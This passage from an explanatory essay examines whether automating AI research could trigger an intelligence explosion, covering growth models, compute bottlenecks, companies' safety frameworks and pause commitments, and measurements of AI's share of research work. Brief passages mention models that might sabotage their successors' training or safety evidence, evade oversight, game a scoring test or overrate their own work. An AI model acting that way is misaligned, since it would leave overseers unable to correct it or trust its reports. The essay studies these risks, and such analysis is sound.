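They got these numbers by comparing growth in the number of papers published in each field with growth in software efficiency. Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, computer vision research largely inspired the "residual connections" used in language models, but the count for language models leaves out computer vision papers. Adding all of them would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

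They also estimated r from company data. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input and people one third, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. That gives an r of about 0.96. This estimate leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than the companies did. Including it would lower the growth in inputs and so raise r.

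The true value could also be lower than the estimates. All the data come from years when companies were adding chips quickly, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Without new chips, such gains would be harder to achieve.

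Other omissions bias the estimates downwards. Most of the estimates exclude improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning or better software for tool use. They also consider only the number of researchers, so they leave out any extra benefit from smarter ones.

Even a precise estimate of r would cover only a limited range of growth. Economists tested the equation on inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply them many times in a few years. Ord adds that the relationship between software quality and progress may not be a simple power of A. Unless we assume that it is, no measurement over a limited range can prove that an explosion will happen or rule it out.

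### Whether chips for experiments run out

The equation includes labour and software but not chips for experiments. It therefore leaves out compute bottlenecks, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, they might think harder before each experiment, pick better ones and learn more from small tests. Economists would then call labour and compute "substitutes". But if every good idea needs a large test run, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips, and labour and compute would be "complements".

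The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where a company lies between these cases. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below 1, labour can do so only up to a limit. If labour and compute start out equally important and σ is 0.83, even an infinite number of researchers would raise total research effort only 32-fold. At a σ of 0.5, they would only double it. A 32-fold increase would be enormous, but it would happen only once. After that, research effort would stay the same while ideas kept getting harder to find.

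In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if chips get cheaper relative to salaries, companies that can easily replace people with chips will buy a lot more chips per employee. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

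The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The second changed only the measure of compute, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments close to the size of the best current model that a company could afford. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

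The two versions differ because the price of computation fell while the models grew. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies spent a growing share of their money on computation, as they would if chips could replace people. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries, and companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests they could not do without them.

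Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Their data on research compute, which the second estimate depends on, are also weak. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

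If σ really is below 1, though, progress in their model could explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and so much easier that a fixed human staff would already be producing an explosion. They find this fairly implausible. More efficient algorithms would not make an explosion possible either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs but also make the frontier model larger in effective terms, so the company can still do only the same number of near-frontier runs.

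In a middle case, with σ equal to 1, extra labour always helps, but less than it would if chips were added too. Ho and Whitfill put the share of compute in research spending at about two thirds, partly from OpenAI's 2024 budget of roughly $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. In the middle case, this share cuts the effective r to a third of its value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Progress in the 17-month example, which ignores compute, would then fizzle out.

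So a lot depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some reason for pessimism. It reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab suggesting that the algorithmic advances that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues observe that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that automated researchers might get better at it. They call the evidence mixed, which seems fair. Until someone settles this question, estimates of r above 1 should not be given much weight.

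*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) adds that companies could run short of chips for training models or for running the AI researchers.

### Tasks that only people can do

Full automation is a strong assumption, and any work left to people could hold up the rest. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to describe the same problem in programs that run partly in parallel, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, then:

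overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of research work ten times faster. A project that took 100 days would then take 19, with 10 days for the unchanged work and 9 for the rest, so research would be 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90 per cent instantly, research would be only ten times as fast. In Duraisamy's own example, making 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65 per cent.

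The formula describes a single project whose steps follow each other. Researchers with several projects could do the human part of one while AI worked on another. In the 90 per cent example, they could then finish up to ten times as many projects, even though each one still took 19 days. How much AI speeds up a field also depends on how strongly the tasks AI does not perform hold back the others. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2026) treats this as a separate quantity from the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

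A more important limitation is that f can change. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both increases the research that each chip can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can perform. Suppose that share starts at 10 per cent, so AI can make research at most ten times as fast. If each doubling of the technology halves the share, three doublings reduce it to 1.25 per cent and raise the maximum speedup to 80 times. If the share shrinks by only 7 per cent with each doubling, the maximum rises to about 12 times. In that slower case, even a very large number of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for people.

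"When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?", a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, covers hardware research as well as software. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that automation can in principle lead to an explosion despite bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both fields. This result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

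### The time each round takes

In practice, AI improves in rounds. Researchers find a better method, train a model with it and put the model to work before the next round begins. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". The growth equation instead treats improvement as continuous, so that a slightly better AI immediately does slightly better research.

The time an improvement takes varies greatly with its kind. Replacing the lithography machines that print the finest chips might take decades, and designing a better pretraining method might take months. An AI can take just seconds to improve the software that connects it to its tools, but repeating this without changing the model would probably soon stop helping.

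Ord shows that the generation time determines whether growth can be "singular", meaning it would reach infinity on a finite date. In a 1985 example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computers design faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round of design takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount of speed, so the total is finite too.

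That rules out reaching infinity, which few people expected, but not very fast growth. Suppose software quality starts at 2 and each three-month round adds the square of the current quality. After a year it would be above three million. Ord thinks each round is more likely to add a constant percentage. Progress would then accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, settle into faster exponential growth and finally level off. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

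Training runs of three months or more are the most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds. In the 17-month example, the third doubling already takes less than three months. If software quality could double only once per three-month run from then on, nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17. But a company can fit more than one doubling into each run by saving up improvements for the next one, or it can keep improving an existing model with further reinforcement learning and better tools. More efficient training also shortens the time needed to reach a given level. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of this can go, and there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

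### Too many researchers at once

Twenty million researchers help only if there are enough separate things for them to do. In the standard equation, λ can make each additional researcher contribute less, but their combined progress has no upper limit, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

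The Stanford economist Philip Trammell proposed a different equation, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* presents the argument. In his equation, labour and existing software quality are complements. Adding researchers speeds up progress, but only towards a limit set by the quality of the existing software. However large the workforce, it must improve the software to raise that limit. For example, if each step in a line of research takes a week and depends on the previous result, a company can complete at most 52 steps of it a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million.

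In Trammell's equation, whether an explosion happens also depends on how well a field can divide up its work, coordinate it and combine the results. AI systems might be better at this than people, as they can copy what they know and read each other's notes very quickly. But Ho and Whitfill say this equation is even harder to estimate than the standard one. Human history may not help much, because no field has ever increased its staff a thousandfold in a year.

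### Data, and what experiments could settle

None of these equations has a separate term for data. If most past gains in "software" came from better training data, a workforce good at inventing algorithms might achieve less than the estimates of r imply. People may also find it hard to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

AI research itself may be less exposed to this problem than most fields. An agent can generate its own feedback by changing a training method and testing whether the result improved. AI systems can also filter existing data, write new practice problems and build the environments in which models train. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if most of the gains came from data. It might produce systems that are excellent at AI research but much weaker in fields where answers can't be checked quickly.

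Ho and Whitfill think researchers have little more to learn from statistics on past progress and would now learn more from experiments. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and see how much each group discovers, which would test the compute objection directly. It could also retrain models with old data and new algorithms, or new data and old algorithms, to separate the effects of data and algorithms. One commenter on the article doubted this approach and would have preferred a study of which tasks AI would need to automate and what makes them hard.

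The most useful experiments would also be the most expensive, because testing whether an improvement discovered on a small model still works at the frontier requires a frontier-scale training run. Few organisations apart from the companies trying to automate the research can afford one.

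## 2023 to early 2026: AI companies treat automated research as both a danger and a goal

The companies best placed to run such experiments were already trying to automate the research and had been writing rules for what to do if they succeeded. Anthropic published the first of these voluntary safety frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework lists abilities that could make a model dangerous and the precautions the company plans to take once a model has them.

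Not every company listed automated AI research as a separate risk from the start. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The company added one for AI research in October 2024 because it feared that AI could advance too fast for anyone to evaluate the new risks. OpenAI counted self-improvement under a broader category called "model autonomy" until April 2025. It then made self-improvement a separate category, reasoning that a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo.

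### Where the companies drew the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months in which steps as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks per step, which would mean 13 steps a year, compared with two or three in 2024.

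Anthropic set a lower bar for speed. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

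Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, two such years fit into one, for an 81-fold gain.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also separates speeding up AI research from replacing the people who do it. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is now "substantially" faster than in the past, though the company gives no number. It reaches the "automation" level if it can do, at about the same cost, all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, which could mean one team or every team. Google DeepMind may judge both levels partly by its own rate of progress, since it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to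 use AI for AI research.

All three companies therefore look for a change in speed and the replacement of people. AI could take over most of the work without meeting either test. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that human researchers alone would progress at a third of their old pace, and AI restores the old pace. Progress would then depend heavily on AI but would be no faster than before. Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 to clarify that this would not count. The company could hand most of its research to AI and remain below the threshold if it still needed some of its researchers.

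That line is a reasonable guard against a fast takeoff, but it does little about the danger that people will lose track of how models are built. Anthropic covers this second danger with a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage. The company expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Google DeepMind similarly tracks whether a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight.

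### What the companies promised to do

OpenAI's response to a Critical model is the strictest on paper. It would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, which it had not done when it published the framework. For a High model, the only measure it lists specifically under self-improvement is stronger security. An internal safety group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

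Google DeepMind concentrates on the theft and use of models. It recommends stronger security at the acceleration level and exceptional security at the automation level, since a thief with enough chips could use such a model to build far more powerful ones. But it says the whole field has to adopt this exceptional security. Before releasing either kind of model, or using it internally in a high-risk way, the company must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it can keep developing the model without one. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April 2026 version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

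Anthropic's position has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

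Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

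Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety or delay until it can. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

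The old promise was less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Still, a company has some reason to keep a promise it would have to drop in public, and after February 2026 Anthropic had promised less.

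*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the new policy's automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

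Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause under the current policy. Anthropic instead plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

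### Deadlines for an automated researcher

Meanwhile, the companies were trying to automate AI research, which they had warned about in their frameworks. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced internal goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI might fail completely but the public should know about the plan. OpenAI has since said it met the intern goal on time.

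The 2028 goal is close to OpenAI's own definition of Critical. An automated researcher better than human scientists would meet that definition, and OpenAI would have to stop development unless it had worked out sufficient safeguards by then. The goal and this condition are compatible, but the framework sets no deadline for the safeguards, even though OpenAI set one for the researcher.

Other companies were less specific. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously.

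Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that humanity would have to choose, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He called this "the ultimate risk". Like Good, he described a chain of ever smarter machines, and he said nobody could know where it would end. He warned that people might no longer control or understand what the systems were doing, and that someone might use them to seize power. Kaplan was optimistic about keeping AI aligned up to roughly human level but less sure about what would happen beyond it.

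Less than three months after the interview, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Its part in the choice Kaplan described now depends on what they do.

### Weston and Foerster: keep people in the loop

Also in December 2025, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argued in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that the industry had picked the wrong goal. They proposed "co-improvement", or building AI specifically to do research with people, which they thought would be both faster and safer than building AI to improve itself without them. Foerster had previously helped create The AI Scientist, a 2024 system meant to carry out research on its own, from the first idea to the finished paper.

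Weston and Foerster point out that AI has long improved itself in a limited sense, since training sets a model's weights automatically. Models now also write some of their own training data, set themselves practice problems and grade their own answers. But models have only begun to change their own architecture and code, and full recursive self-improvement is still theoretical. On this view, there is still time to decide where in the process people should stay involved.

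Weston and Foerster base their argument for speed on past breakthroughs, which usually combined a new method with new data. For example, the image-recognition network AlexNet needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Researchers found each combination only after many dead ends. Weston and Foerster expect people and AI to find the next one faster together, because they are good at different things. They also note that AI became much better at coding after developers worked on coding directly. Developers could do the same for collaboration, with benchmarks and training data for skills such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment with a colleague and working out why it failed.

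The safety argument is that people who take part at every step have more chances to notice and correct a bad direction. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, since "solving AI" does not by itself include meeting people's needs.

Weston and Foerster's safety argument is stronger than their argument about speed, for which they offer no experiment. People may well speed up research while AI is worse than they are at important parts of it. Once AI is better at nearly everything, waiting for a person could take up most of the time, as Amdahl's law implies. A company in a race would then have a reason to remove the person. Weston and Foerster themselves expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their proposal could give people more influence over how that system turns out, but it does not avoid building one.

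### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Executives' statements and position papers are a poor guide to what most people in the field think. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews about automated AI research with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

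Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people who worry about a subject may be more willing to discuss it. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through personal recommendations and contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme also funded the study. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, and do not claim a consensus in the field.

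The coding of the interviews is another weakness. Field alone decided which themes to look for, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Claude sorted the participants into categories for four of the questions, including how seriously they took the risk. The interviewers also defined the subject broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. That could include both a good coding assistant and a system that replaces the whole staff, which would be more alarming.

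In 18 interviews, participants described automated research as a risk that makes other risks worse. For example, faster AI research would mean that models that can help with cyberattacks or weapons arrive sooner. In 17, they feared that regulation, institutions and human understanding would adapt too slowly. Six raised the concentration of power, since whoever automated research first might pull ahead faster than anyone could catch up. Six mentioned people losing their jobs or their relevance, and three mentioned commercial pressure to cut corners on safety. These counts do not support the abstract's claim that power concentration was among the most frequent concerns.

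Some participants feared automated research without believing it would cause an explosion. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The most common constraint, mentioned in 11, was computing power. Fifteen participants distinguished running experiments from having or recognising good ideas, and they often expected the latter to be harder for AI. One company researcher expected a much more gradual change and rejected the idea of a single moment when somebody "will try it and get it working". If that researcher is right, there may never be a single point at which to make the decision Kaplan described.

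Company and academic researchers differed most on whether steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research. Those at frontier companies mostly thought they would, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. All the frontier company researchers took the scenarios seriously and said that colleagues discussed them regularly, with encouragement from their leaders. One PhD student said that raising them at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

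Both groups had explanations for the gap. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and sceptics noted that companies have to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies. The study included seven company researchers and nine academics, which is enough to show that the gap exists but not to determine which explanation is right.

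Participants also discussed whether companies would release models that could do AI research. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep such models for internal or government use. In the results section, 20 people clearly addressed the question. Half of them expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The results section's numbers are better to use because they exclude people who gave no clear answer and count mixed views separately.

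People who expected secrecy most often argued that a released model would also help competitors. The next most common reason was limited computing power. One former company researcher expected companies to get more value from using their computing power for their own research, and guessed that $100,000 of it might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. But a startup founder argued that holding back their best product would be expensive for companies, because they have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it.

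The group was divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from companies or governments. Some participants thought enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance, and others feared that an early limit would block useful work. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about.

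Anthropic had this problem with its own threshold. In April 2026 it had to clarify that "doubling" meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. It changed the definition again in July and acknowledged that the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement had "proven difficult to operationalize".

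## 2025 and 2026: how much of model development AI now does

A threshold for automated research works only if someone can measure how much of the research AI does. The companies published few such measurements before 2026, but an early sign of a closed loop came in May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to improve a program in rounds. People supply the starting program and an automatic way to score it. The models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the next round builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind applied it to a piece of code that multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve made that code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

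So Gemini models had helped to train Gemini models. The gain was small, since 1 per cent of a 90-day training run is about 22 hours. People had also chosen which code to improve and how to score it. Over the next eighteen months AI took on much more of model development, though the share varies by task and estimates differ depending on who makes them.

### Writing and reviewing code

AI does a larger share of the coding than of any other part of model development. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code.

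This figure counts lines of code that went into production. It may be slightly low, because the records that attribute lines to Claude have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not people. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither number measures how much of the thinking Claude did. Code that Claude writes counts the same whether an engineer described the change in detail or only mentioned a problem and left Claude to solve it.

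Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When code takes less effort to produce, people also ask for code they would previously have done without. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27 per cent of the work employees did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as building nice-to-have dashboards.

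Some of that extra work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so in practice nobody would have made them.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research productivity, in a post whose conclusions some of his colleagues dispute. He points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if each line of code still needs the same amount of other work. An engineer who used to spend half the day writing code and the other half on planning, meetings and testing could then at most double their output, even if coding took no time. To write eight times as much code in the same hours, the engineer would have to spend at most a quarter as much time per line on the other work. Claude may have taken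 over some of the planning and testing, or many of the new lines may need little of either because little depends on them.

A poll in March 2026 gave a lower number. Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, with what they would have produced without AI. It told them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In the earlier survey, employees had reported a 50 per cent productivity boost. Anthropic thinks the true figure for March was somewhat below four, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

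Anthropic says many of its staff thought the quality of Claude's code was worse than that of their colleagues' code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they do not all agree. The company also tracks how often a Claude Code session clearly succeeds without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, so its mistakes affect these figures. Changes in the mix of tasks from month to month may also affect them.

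Claude also now reviews every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it goes in. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on the company's past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. It would have missed the rest, which is a reason to keep people reading code too.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

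AI does particularly well when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. For example, Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

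Claude's 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world speedup. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent, by contrast, came from code in use at Google, where engineers already had every reason to remove the easy inefficiencies. The exercise is more useful for comparing one model with the next, or with a person, on the same code. By that comparison, Claude went from slightly below a skilled researcher to far above one in less than a year.

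Checking other people's results also has a clear goal. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the findings. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

A more ambitious test concerned whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so a method that works between two models might help. Researchers could measure a method by how much of the gap it recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60 points and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80, a method that gets the strong model to 70 recovers half the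 gap.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23 per cent of the gap, while Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. On the 60-to-80 scale, these results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents came up with their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum.

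The agents worked far more hours than the people did, 800 in total, or about ten times what two people work in a normal week. But those hours cost roughly $18,000 in computing power, or $22.50 an hour, much less than a frontier company pays its researchers. Nine agents running day and night could complete 800 hours of work in less than four days.

Two caveats matter more than the difference in hours. First, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and turning a vague worry into a problem that can be scored is a large part of research. Second, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Agents that can check their score repeatedly may find a method that works better on the test than on the underlying problem. Still, two years earlier no AI system could have spent days on an open research question and produced anything useful.

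### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a problem. For example, when a training run keeps crashing or a model does unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, someone has to decide what to look at next. Anthropic used records of real sessions from January to March 2026 to test whether Claude could make these decisions.

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude Code took a detour that set the investigation back.
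2. It showed various Claude models everything up to that moment and asked what they would do next.
3. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could move that figure by about eight points in either direction.

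The 64 per cent comes only from moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so it does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

Together, the two results suggest that if researchers went wrong half the time, Mythos Preview would propose the better step in about 42 per cent of cases overall. It would do so in most cases only if they went wrong more than about two thirds of the time, which seems unlikely for skilled researchers. A model like this could still be useful as a second opinion, particularly if people can tell when they are stuck. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is some evidence that research judgement, like other abilities, is improving with newer models.

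### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, measures how much the whole research organisation uses agents. OpenAI found that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked.

The figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much as one that finds a bug in a core training run in the same time. It therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has three artificial researchers for each human one. It does show a change in how researchers work, as a growing number of them keep four or more agents running at once.

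Agents also use a lot of computing power. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, measures the text and code that AI tools produced for OpenAI's staff. In June 2026 the median researcher's tools generated more than 50 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025. For staff in legal roles the increase was 13-fold.

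The agents' use of this computing power has also changed. OpenAI sorted their output into Epoch AI's task categories and found that in January 2026 most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown, but the agents were also using much more computing power to give technical help and monitor training runs. One internal team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and attendance at other teams' office hours has fallen. Researchers also post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI can tell, they have not taken their questions to another channel staffed by people.

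High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. But this is weak evidence about how much they influence plans, because a plan takes few words, and one sentence advising a team to abandon a project could matter more than ten thousand lines of code.

Anthropic tried to measure the division of labour more directly. In September 2026 it published an index of how far Claude had automated its research and development, along with measurements of oversight and of how the company divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the aim is to let the public see how far AI is building the next version of itself.

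*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each one on Epoch's 0-to-5 scale.

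In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the measured work, up from below 1 per cent in February. At this level, 4 on the scale, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task. Claude collaborated with people or took a larger role in over 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

Some of the rise from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months may come from how the scale works. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all up to it at about the same time. The rise could then slow if the remaining tasks are the ones where AI is furthest from working alone. Claude also did the rating, and a model might consistently overrate its own work. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, such a bias would distort each month's figure more than the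 change between them.

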